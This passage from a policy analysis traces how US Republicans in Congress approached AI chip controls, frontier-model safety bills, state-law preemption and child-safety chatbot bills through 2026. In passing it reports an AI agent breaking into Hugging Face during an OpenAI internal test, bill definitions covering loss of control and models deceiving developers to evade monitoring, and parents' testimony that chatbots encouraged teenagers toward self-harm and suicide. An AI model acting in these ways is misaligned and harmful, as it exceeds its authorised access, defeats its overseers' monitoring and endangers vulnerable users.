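Critics continued to argue that controls would cause the United States to lose its lead. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalled voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, which led foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. He noted that Huawei had shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The comparison is fair, but the figures don't show how many Huawei would have sold if American chips had been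 freely available. Nvidia and other companies had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That position became harder to defend after Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software.

By then, safety advocates were openly part of the coalition. Alex Bores, a Democratic New York legislator, had recently co-founded a group favoring stronger AI regulation and export controls. He hoped the scandal would be the "final nail in the coffin" for supporters of chip sales to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, saw as high as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*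 (2026).

The security argument alone cannot explain this progress, since Banks made much the same argument in 2025 and lost. It gave members of both parties a reason to vote together, but Nvidia and the White House could still defeat them until the scandal weakened the company and the administration began to negotiate. The bills, as Eastland described them, would not require any American developer to test a model. On 4 December they still needed final votes in both chambers and Trump's signature.

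## Republicans in Congress who kept catastrophic risk on the agenda, 2024 to 2026

The chip bills targeted Chinese developers and imposed few requirements on American ones. A smaller group of Republicans also wanted safety rules for American companies. In April 2024, Mitt Romney published a framework for federal oversight of the most powerful models with Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. The framework covered only the danger that AI would help someone carry out a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attack.

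In December 2024 they turned the framework into a bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. They called it the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a month before Trump made AI "dominance" the goal of his own order. Romney was about to retire, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

Romney's argument was about national security. The Republicans who took up the subject after him also had other motives, including distrust of large technology companies and a desire to replace many state laws with one federal standard. Their bills therefore differ in what they would require of companies and who would enforce the rules.

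### Hawley's distrust of the companies

Since his 2023 framework with Blumenthal, Hawley had wanted AI developers to be licensed and open to lawsuits. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. The department already oversees the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has experience handling dangerous secrets.

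Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a guide to the bill, says developers would have to give the department any materials it requested, including code, training data, model weights and details of the system's architecture. A summary of a company's own tests would not be enough. Biden's order had asked for much less. Nancy Mace's 2024 warning about a "target list" for foreign spies would apply far more strongly to a department that held copies of the weights.

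Within 360 days the energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it every year. The plan would cover the test results, existential and economic risks, ways of monitoring hardware and cloud computing, and recommendations on standards or licensing. The two senators had proposed licensing in 2023, but two years later they proposed collecting evidence first and letting Congress decide whether to require licenses.

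Testing before release can miss dangers that appear only when many people use a model. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has said such tests are important but "not enough", and urged lawmakers to add reporting of harmful incidents. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department's annual updates to Congress would only partly address his concern.

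By September 2026 the Trump administration was doing some informal testing. Hawley told reporters he was glad of it but wanted to "put a little more process around it" to ensure it continued, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) reports that Hawley had also opened an inquiry into AI's "existential risk".

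Hawley wrote his other bill on the subject, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. If one broke into a hospital's network, for instance, the hospital might be able to recover its losses from the agent's developer and operator.

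Lawsuits need no new agency, so they are a good fit for a senator who distrusts technology companies and belongs to a party that dislikes regulators. They work less well against the largest disasters, because a company that can pay a hospital's repair bill may be unable to pay for a failed power grid. Fear of being sued therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

Hawley's approach has some support elsewhere in his party. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted a large AI bill with one section on an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and another requiring companies to take part. The bill also includes rules on children's online safety and Hawley's chatbot bill, according to the table of contents from her office.

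### Obernolte and a single national standard

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the House task force on AI in 2024. All its members backed a set of 85 recommendations, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which covered workforce training and AI literacy, among other subjects.

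On 23 July they introduced its core as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, noted that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The bill left out the draft's protections for employees who report dangers, which Obernolte had proposed separately in 2025.

The duties grow with the size of the company:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Biden's order, would have to publish a report on each new model it releases, including its assessments of catastrophic risk. It would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident.
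- Over a three-year period, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish a safety framework and follow it, register with the department, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- If revenue exceeded $5 billion and spending reached $10 billion, the developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the department, to assess its safety measures at least every six months.

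The annual auditor would check whether a company had kept the promises in its own framework, and the verification organization would have the harder job of judging whether those promises were good enough.

Obernolte and Trahan use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, including its thresholds for casualties and damage. A critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Discrimination and lost jobs are not covered.

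Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, explained the bill's size thresholds in a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. He said the bill dealt with "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spared smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". This argument addresses Vance and Sacks's earlier complaint that safety rules protect large companies from start-ups.

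Under the exemption, a new company could spend $5 billion training a model, sell almost nothing for three years, and face only the lightest duties, however dangerous the model was. The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods may eventually produce equally capable models with less computing power.

### How safe is safe enough

The verification organizations would judge developers by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million. The model would pass easily if it were also likely to produce $1 billion in benefits.

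This test lets a useful model through even if some danger remains, which fits Obernolte's stated aim of protecting people "without undermining American innovation". But it depends on numbers nobody can measure well. If the chance of disaster in the example were 1 in 50, the expected loss would be $2 billion and the model would fail. Experts who disagree about whether a model could escape human control may easily differ by that much. Most of the benefits would also go to the developer and its customers, while a disaster could harm people who had never used the model.

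Under Obernolte and Trahan's proposal, a verification organization would be immune from lawsuits over a disaster involving a model it had assessed, unless someone could prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, few firms might accept the work. The organization would still have a reason to be careful, because it could lose its license if models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected. Hawley and Murphy's bill uses the threat of lawsuits to make AI companies careful, whereas Obernolte and Trahan's proposal limits that threat for the firms that check those companies.

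### Emergency orders from the commerce secretary

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", whereas Biden's order gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a model. A company that disobeyed a suspension or restriction could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

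The secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting no more than 45 days, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. It could continue after that only if the secretary made a new finding based on current facts. The company could challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

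Obernolte and Trahan set strict time limits but a loose standard for acting. They define an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending" and set no minimum probability. Read literally, this could cover a risk that exists today even if the disaster would take years to arrive. A cautious secretary might never use the power, while a hostile one might use it too readily.

Obernolte's bill would also guard against misuse of other powers by making an emergency order the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In 2024 Republicans had complained that Biden went around Congress and that his reporting requirement would lead to a system of permission. The bill would give the government far more power than Biden had claimed, but Congress would grant that power and set its limits. A developer would have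 to register before working on a frontier model but could release one without waiting for approval.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an incident that OpenAI had disclosed that week as a reason for supporting the bill. An AI agent in one of the company's internal tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. She said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" and that the country needed both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

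### What one standard would do to state laws

The single standard gave Republicans a reason to support new federal regulation, because it could also remove state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that this figure rests on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

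The June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws.

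The July bill narrowed the subjects covered and dropped the time limit. Roll Call still reported a three-year limit in September, but the introduced text has none. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk in three areas: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could keep laws protecting children and laws that apply to businesses generally. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office named frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. The word "new" might lead companies and states to argue in court about requirements already in force.

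On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would treat the federal rules as a minimum and let states keep stricter ones. If Congress required one audit a year and California required two, companies would need only the federal audit under the July text, but California could still require two under the revision.

That change would satisfy many safety advocates but remove much of what Obernolte wanted, since companies would again face different rules in different states. Trahan had not released the revised text by the end of November, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would support it.

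Obernolte hoped to pass that summer's AI legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US are trying to entrench weak AI regulation", 2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The legislation it describes would write CAISI into law with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The June draft has a section on CAISI and the FRONTIER Act does not, so he may have hoped to pass more of the original package. A separate House bill, posted on the Science Committee Republicans' website, would also establish a federal center to evaluate AI systems.

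Some Republicans outside Congress did not want federal rules to replace state ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wrote a bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, but the White House told Utah's Senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

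### A security agency with a kill switch

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Trahan, by contrast, said she preferred to keep AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open" rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus".

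According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill's rules would apply to a system if the computing to train it cost more than $100 million and a company that offered it to others had earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Read literally, this would let a company sell a new model for some time before the rules applied.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. An agent copying itself between computers could do a great deal of damage in 15 days. A kill switch also works only on computers the company can reach, so it would not stop a model if someone had stolen its weights and was running them elsewhere.

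The Kill Switch Act's definitions seem to exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared. The bill covers systems offered to outside customers and incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but OpenAI's agent was using an unreleased model during an internal test.

The FRONTIER Act would probably come closer to covering the break-in. Its duties extend to models a company uses internally, and its exemption for deliberate tests applies only when a model deceives its developer. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the break-in as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that term.

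### Thune's narrower plan

John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, was the most powerful Republican working on a bill to address catastrophic AI risk. He and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had won committee approval for an AI accountability bill in the previous Congress. Their new plan would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Basu described it as narrower than other proposals.

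Thune called it the "right approach" in September but was unsure it would get "any traction". He and Klobuchar had not yet released the text. Cruz was also working on it, two years after he had attacked the AI Safety Institute as radical. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

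Such a limited plan might attract Republicans who would reject emergency orders or mandatory transfers of model weights. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, for example, wanted the industry to write its own rules first and said Congress "could codify some of them" afterward. But Roll Call reported that Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week, even though AI executives had just issued new warnings about their technology. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both opposed forcing the companies to slow down.

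### The five measures compared

None of the five measures had become law when Congress entered December 2026.

| Measure | Risks covered | Duty on companies | Enforcer | Effect on state law | Lead sponsors and co-sponsors | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Loss of control, weaponization, and harm to civil liberties, competition and jobs | Join federal testing and hand over materials | Energy Department | None reported | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No floor vote by mid-September |
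| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk, including evasion of control | Publish safety frameworks, undergo audits, report incidents | Commerce Department, attorneys general | Blocks state rules in three areas; revision would keep stricter ones | Obernolte (R); at first 2 R and 3 D co-sponsors, 11 in all by November | In committee; revised text awaited |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Serious incidents with powerful systems | Keep a means of shutdown, report incidents | Homeland Security | None reported | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | In committee on 26 November |
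| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by AI agents | Pay for harm | Courts | None reported | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Pending in November |
| Thune-Klobuchar plan | Catastrophic risk | Test models, report risks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Text unreleased in mid-September |

Jacobson and colleagues' state cases suggested what kind of bill Republicans would accept. The FRONTIER Act is closer to that kind of bill than Biden's order was, and it attracted conservative sponsors. Without a vote, it is unclear how many other Republicans would have supported it.

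### How NOTUS classified members of Congress

In 2026, NOTUS tried to find out where each member of Congress stood on AI. Anusha Mathur, an editor there, gathered members' public statements and bills, then classified each member as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. Sponsoring a bill to preserve state regulation usually counted as critical, while calling for easier permits for AI infrastructure counted as positive.

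She emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, and she changed some labels in response. She reported a total of 256 members (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents), though the party figures add up to 255.

Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15 percent critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60 percent were critical and fewer than 15 percent positive. If the Republican percentages refer to the 118 she classified, at most 17 were critical. Tom McClintock, a California Republican, told her what she found to be his party's typical view: "The less government is involved in this, the better."

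Mathur called her method "inherently subjective", and she classified fewer than half of the 535 members. Those who had said enough about AI to be classified probably held stronger opinions than the rest, which could make the parties look further apart than they are.

Members could also influence their own labels, and about a dozen Democrats moved from critical to mixed after their staff objected. If "nearly 60 percent" means about 80 Democrats, the critical share before those objections would have been close to 70 percent. Only one Republican asked for a change, to make clear he was very positive about AI.

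The labels are least useful for judging support for safety rules. A Republican can want more data centers and also want the government to test the models that run in them, as Trump's AI Action Plan proposed. Obernolte wants the United States to lead the world in AI, and he wrote the most detailed frontier safety bill in the House. A Democrat who worries about electricity bills may have no opinion about humans losing control of AI. The survey is good evidence that the parties talk about AI differently, but it probably undercounts Republicans who would accept safety rules for frontier models.

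### Exceptions or a faction

These Republicans were not a faction by the end of 2026, because they had neither a common program nor enough votes to make party leaders bargain with them. They wanted to give authority to different departments or to the courts, and they disagreed about state laws. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in a House of 435. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer but that none had reached the floor by 17 September.

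Their clearest victory came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on most state AI laws from a budget bill. Nearly every Republican senator voted to remove it, so the vote does not show how many were concerned about catastrophic risk. A senator could have voted that way to defend his state's authority, to keep its child safety laws, or because the proposal had become unpopular.

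These Republicans were exceptions, but several held important posts. Thune could decide what reached the Senate floor, and Cruz chaired the committee most likely to handle an AI bill. Thune's plan still moved no faster than the others, which suggests that a lack of influence was not the only obstacle. He was still waiting for agreement within the Senate, and any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

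Republicans lose those posts in January 2027, when Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Their votes will still matter. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, far more than had put their names to any of these bills.

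## Child protection as a route to Republican support, 2025 to 2026

Few Republican senators sponsored a bill about catastrophic risk, but more of them sponsored one about chatbots and children. By May 2026 Hawley's GUARD Act had 20 sponsors, seven of them Republicans. It would bar minors from companion chatbots, which developers design to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Two of the seven, Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, had also written proposals for testing advanced models. The other five (Katie Britt, Tom Cotton, James Lankford, Mike Lee and Pete Ricketts) had not led any of the frontier-safety bills before Congress.

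People who want rules for frontier models could see child protection as an opening, since a senator who has supported regulating one kind of AI harm may be more willing to regulate another. It could also be a diversion if Congress protects children, takes credit for dealing with AI and leaves the most capable models unregulated.

### Hawley's inquiry and the September 2025 hearing

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the Senate subcommittee he chaired would investigate whether the products enabled the exploitation of children and whether the company had misled the public about its safeguards.

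Hawley demanded every version of the rules, the names of the people who had changed them, and Meta's safety reviews, red-team reports and incident logs about minors. Biden's order had required frontier developers to provide some of the same kinds of records, but about weapons and cyberattacks rather than children.

Both parties put pressure on Meta. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, signed a letter of concern with Hawley, Britt and others (Chalfant, 2025, *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*). According to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, 44 state attorneys general also urged stricter standards, and by the end of August Meta had announced new limits on what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers.

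The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing Hawley held on 16 September. Megan Garcia testified that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of sexual role play with chatbots on Character.AI, one of which claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. Matthew Raine said ChatGPT had started as his 16-year-old son's homework helper and ended as a "suicide coach". A mother who had sued as Jane Doe said her son had begun harming himself while using Character.AI and now lived in a treatment center.

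Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents, said the problem was much wider. The group's polling found that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, while only 37 percent of parents knew their children used AI. The group had also tested Meta's chatbot with accounts posing as 14-year-olds. When the testers made obvious references to suicide, only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help.

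The senators heard only from critics of the companies. Zuckerberg declined to testify, and the parents' legal claims were still unresolved. Two days after the hearing, Hawley sent document requests to other chatbot developers, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

### Why this harm persuaded Republicans

The parents were describing what had already happened to their own sons, whereas a senator who acts on loss of control has to accept a forecast that experts dispute. Durbin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, called child safety online "one of the few issues that unites a very diverse caucus". He recalled that when he chaired the full committee, its most conservative and most liberal members had voted together after hearing from families.

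Doe's testimony also answered the common conservative objection that parents, not the government, should supervise children. She had set screen-time limits, used parental controls and kept her son off social media. She said the chatbot had turned him against his family's church and had suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response to the screen-time limits. Hawley presented this as an attack on her parental authority and argued that it made no sense to blame families if a product could get past a parent this careful.

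Republicans had also spent years fighting social media companies over children's safety. Blackburn and Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, had passed the Senate 91 to 3 but failed in the House. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the senators that the country "did not act decisively on social media as it emerged" and should not wait again. Blackburn pointed out that the law already keeps children out of liquor stores and strip clubs. A Republican could therefore support limits on chatbots as an extension of familiar rules, without accepting any theory about where AI was heading.

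Hawley still drew that distinction in September 2026, after AI executives had warned that their technology might threaten humanity. He said he did not know whether they were right. He wanted to hold companies responsible for their products "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

### What the GUARD Act would require

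Hawley introduced the bill on 28 October 2025 at a press conference with grieving parents and four co-sponsors, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The Judiciary Committee replaced the text before sending the bill to the full Senate. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) contains both versions.

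| | As introduced, October 2025 | As reported, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of almost any general chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| What counts as a companion | A chatbot designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and either responds to the user with affection or emotional engagement or plays a lasting character |
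| Reminder that the chatbot is AI | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Offense concerning suicide, self-harm and violence | Encouraging anyone | Soliciting, inducing or coercing minors |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Both versions exclude chatbots that can discuss only a narrow subject, such as an airline's booking assistant. The May version has separate rules for AI companions and for chatbots in general.

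A company that offers an AI companion would have to freeze every existing account on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment. It could restore an account only after establishing that the user was an adult, and asking for a date of birth would not be enough. The company could check an identity document or rely on age information that a bank, app store or operating system had already verified. It would have to bar anyone it identified as a minor, even if the child's parents approved.

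All general chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human, and none could claim to be a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer. It would be a crime to offer a chatbot to the public while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them toward suicide or violence. Each offense would carry a fine. The U.S. attorney general could seek civil penalties of the same size for breaches of the age and disclosure rules, and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop the breaches, but families would gain no new right to sue.

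The new definition of a companion clearly covers a chatbot that plays the same fictional boyfriend every evening, but less clearly covers a general assistant. ChatGPT might count as one if it simulated a lasting relationship with a user who confided in it, as Raine said it had with his son. OpenAI would then have to check users' ages or design the product to avoid such relationships.

Critics of the bill also appealed to parental authority. The digital rights group EFF objected that it "doesn't give parents a choice" and warned that companies would have to collect sensitive identity data even for ordinary chatbots such as search assistants. The committee's narrower age checks address much of the complaint about data collection but not the one about parental choice. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) accused Hawley of "cutting parents out of the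 equation" and argued that many companions can help minors as tutors or coaches. Torney had told the senators that no minor should use AI companions, and Garcia wanted to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots.

### Rival bills and their status in December 2026

Other senators proposed rules that relied less on a ban, and every rival bill had sponsors from both parties:

- Cruz and Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act days before the Judiciary Committee considered Hawley's bill on 30 April. The Raines, Garcia and another mother, Mandi Furniss, wrote to the leaders of the two committees involved to ask for tough protections, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026).
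- John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes its aims as child safety, privacy and "parental empowerment".
- Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, followed in July with a bill that would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children, according to News 12 Westchester's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

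The GUARD Act was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of June. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved four child-safety measures on addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. None of the chatbot bills appears to have become law by early December.

One of the four was KOSA. The House had passed its own package, the KIDS Act, on 29 June, with Republicans voting 162 to 32 for it and Democrats 104 to 85. According to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*, Blackburn and Blumenthal refused to support the House version because it dropped the duty of care. When Blumenthal tried to pass the Senate version without a recorded vote before the election recess, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that it would lead platforms to suppress lawful speech.

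More than four-fifths of the Republicans who voted supported the House package, compared with just over half of the Democrats. Republicans usually resist regulation, but this package was easier to vote for because it didn't include the duty of care. Both chambers wanted Congress to protect children online, but they could not agree on a law.

### Which state laws preemption would spare

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order against state AI laws. He called for a national standard that protected children, and told his advisers to recommend to Congress a law that would not override "child safety protections". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that this wording was missing from a leaked draft.

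The child safety exemption covered only the recommendation to Congress. Trump also ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, the commerce secretary to list "onerous" ones, and officials to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on that list. None of these instructions exempted child safety laws. Officials could therefore sue over a state's chatbot law even if the bill they sent to Congress exempted it.

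Frontier-safety laws had no exemption. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones. California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety information, is an obvious target for both measures.

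Child-safety campaigners were not reassured. *Trump’s AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States*, from the campaign group PACT, called the order "an insult to parents", and Futurism argued that it endangered many state rules protecting children. However, the order could not cancel a state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

Later proposals separated the two kinds of law more clearly.

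| Proposal | State child-safety laws | State frontier-safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order: lawsuits, review and funding limits | No exemption | No exemption |
| December 2025 order: recommendation to Congress | Exempt | Could be overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Exempt | New duties blocked in three areas |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Exempt | Stricter laws could stand |

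The GUARD Act treats state law much as Trahan's revision does. It would leave in force any state rule that protects chatbot users at least as well as the Act does. Hawley and his co-sponsors therefore wrote the kind of federal minimum that frontier-safety advocates wanted, but only for chatbots.

### Does child protection open the way to frontier rules?

The parents' testimony overlaps with the case for frontier rules. Doe asked for safety testing and independent certification before companies release AI products to the public. Raine accused OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing into a week to beat its competitors. People worried about catastrophic risk make the same kind of complaint about AI companies. IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* concluded from the hearing that child-safety and AI-safety advocates were finding more common ground.

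The two subjects also share sponsors, but mostly people who already cared about both. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licensing frontier models two years before the hearing, so they cannot have got the idea from the parents. At the hearing, Blumenthal mentioned that framework and then said that harm to children "demands action on its own as a separate issue". Separating the subjects may have been the right tactic, since a narrow bill is easier to pass, but it also lets legislators vote for one without committing to the other.

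Liability is the most promising precedent. Hawley and Blumenthal argued at the hearing that AI companies should be liable in court for the harm they cause, and Blumenthal compared chatbots to cars with defective brakes. Durbin announced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over harm from AI systems generally. A year later Hawley applied the same reasoning in his bill on AI agents. The argument also applies, with little change, to much larger disasters. But Hawley had favored lawsuits since 2023, so the parents strengthened a case he was already making.

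The GUARD Act would do less for testing, because it requires no tests before release. A company that saw its chatbot encourage self-harm in a test would have a reason to fix the problem, since releasing the chatbot anyway would be a serious legal risk. But the law might also give companies a reason to avoid testing, because without test results it would be harder to prove that they knew about the danger. The "reckless disregard" standard weakens that incentive but does not remove it.

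The GUARD Act also wouldn't build much expertise about frontier models. It gives enforcement to the Justice Department rather than CAISI, and officials would learn mainly about age checks and conversations with minors. The committee added a clause that bars the attorney general from using the law to regulate "the development, deployment, or general operation" of AI beyond what the bill covers, so officials would need new legislation to turn it into a rule for frontier models.

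Utah is a more direct test of whether child protection can win Republican support. Doug Fiefia's failed frontier bill also required child-protection plans for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. This requirement did not overcome the White House's opposition. It may have helped the bill pass its House committee, but there is no way to know how the frontier provisions would have done alone.

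California enacted a frontier AI law and a chatbot law within weeks of each other. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) dates the state's burst of AI legislation to September and October 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier law, on 29 September and SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, on 13 October. Legislators had approved both in September, so the chatbot law neither led to the frontier law nor prevented it. New York already had a frontier law when its governor announced strict limits on chatbots for minors in the fall of 2026 (Deutschlandfunk Nova, *Chatbots für Minderjährige beschränkt*, "Chatbots restricted for minors"). However, Democrats controlled both states, so neither had to win over a Republican majority.

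### Could Congress trade one for the other?

Child-safety bills moved further in Congress than frontier-safety bills did. By August 2026 the House had passed the KIDS Act, and two Senate committees had approved bills that covered chatbots, while the main frontier-safety bills had not cleared committee. This could be because child protection was using up Congress's limited time for technology, or because it was simply more popular.

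The timing gives little support to the first explanation. Obernolte and Trahan wrote and introduced the FRONTIER Act during the same summer, and Cruz worked on Thune's catastrophic-risk plan after introducing his chatbot bill. Opposition from individual senators was a more visible obstacle. Paul objected to KOSA, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

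In June 2026 the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from AI copies. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) lists no federal safety standard for frontier models among the concessions. Under such a deal, Congress could have taken credit for protecting children while blocking California's frontier AI law without replacing it.

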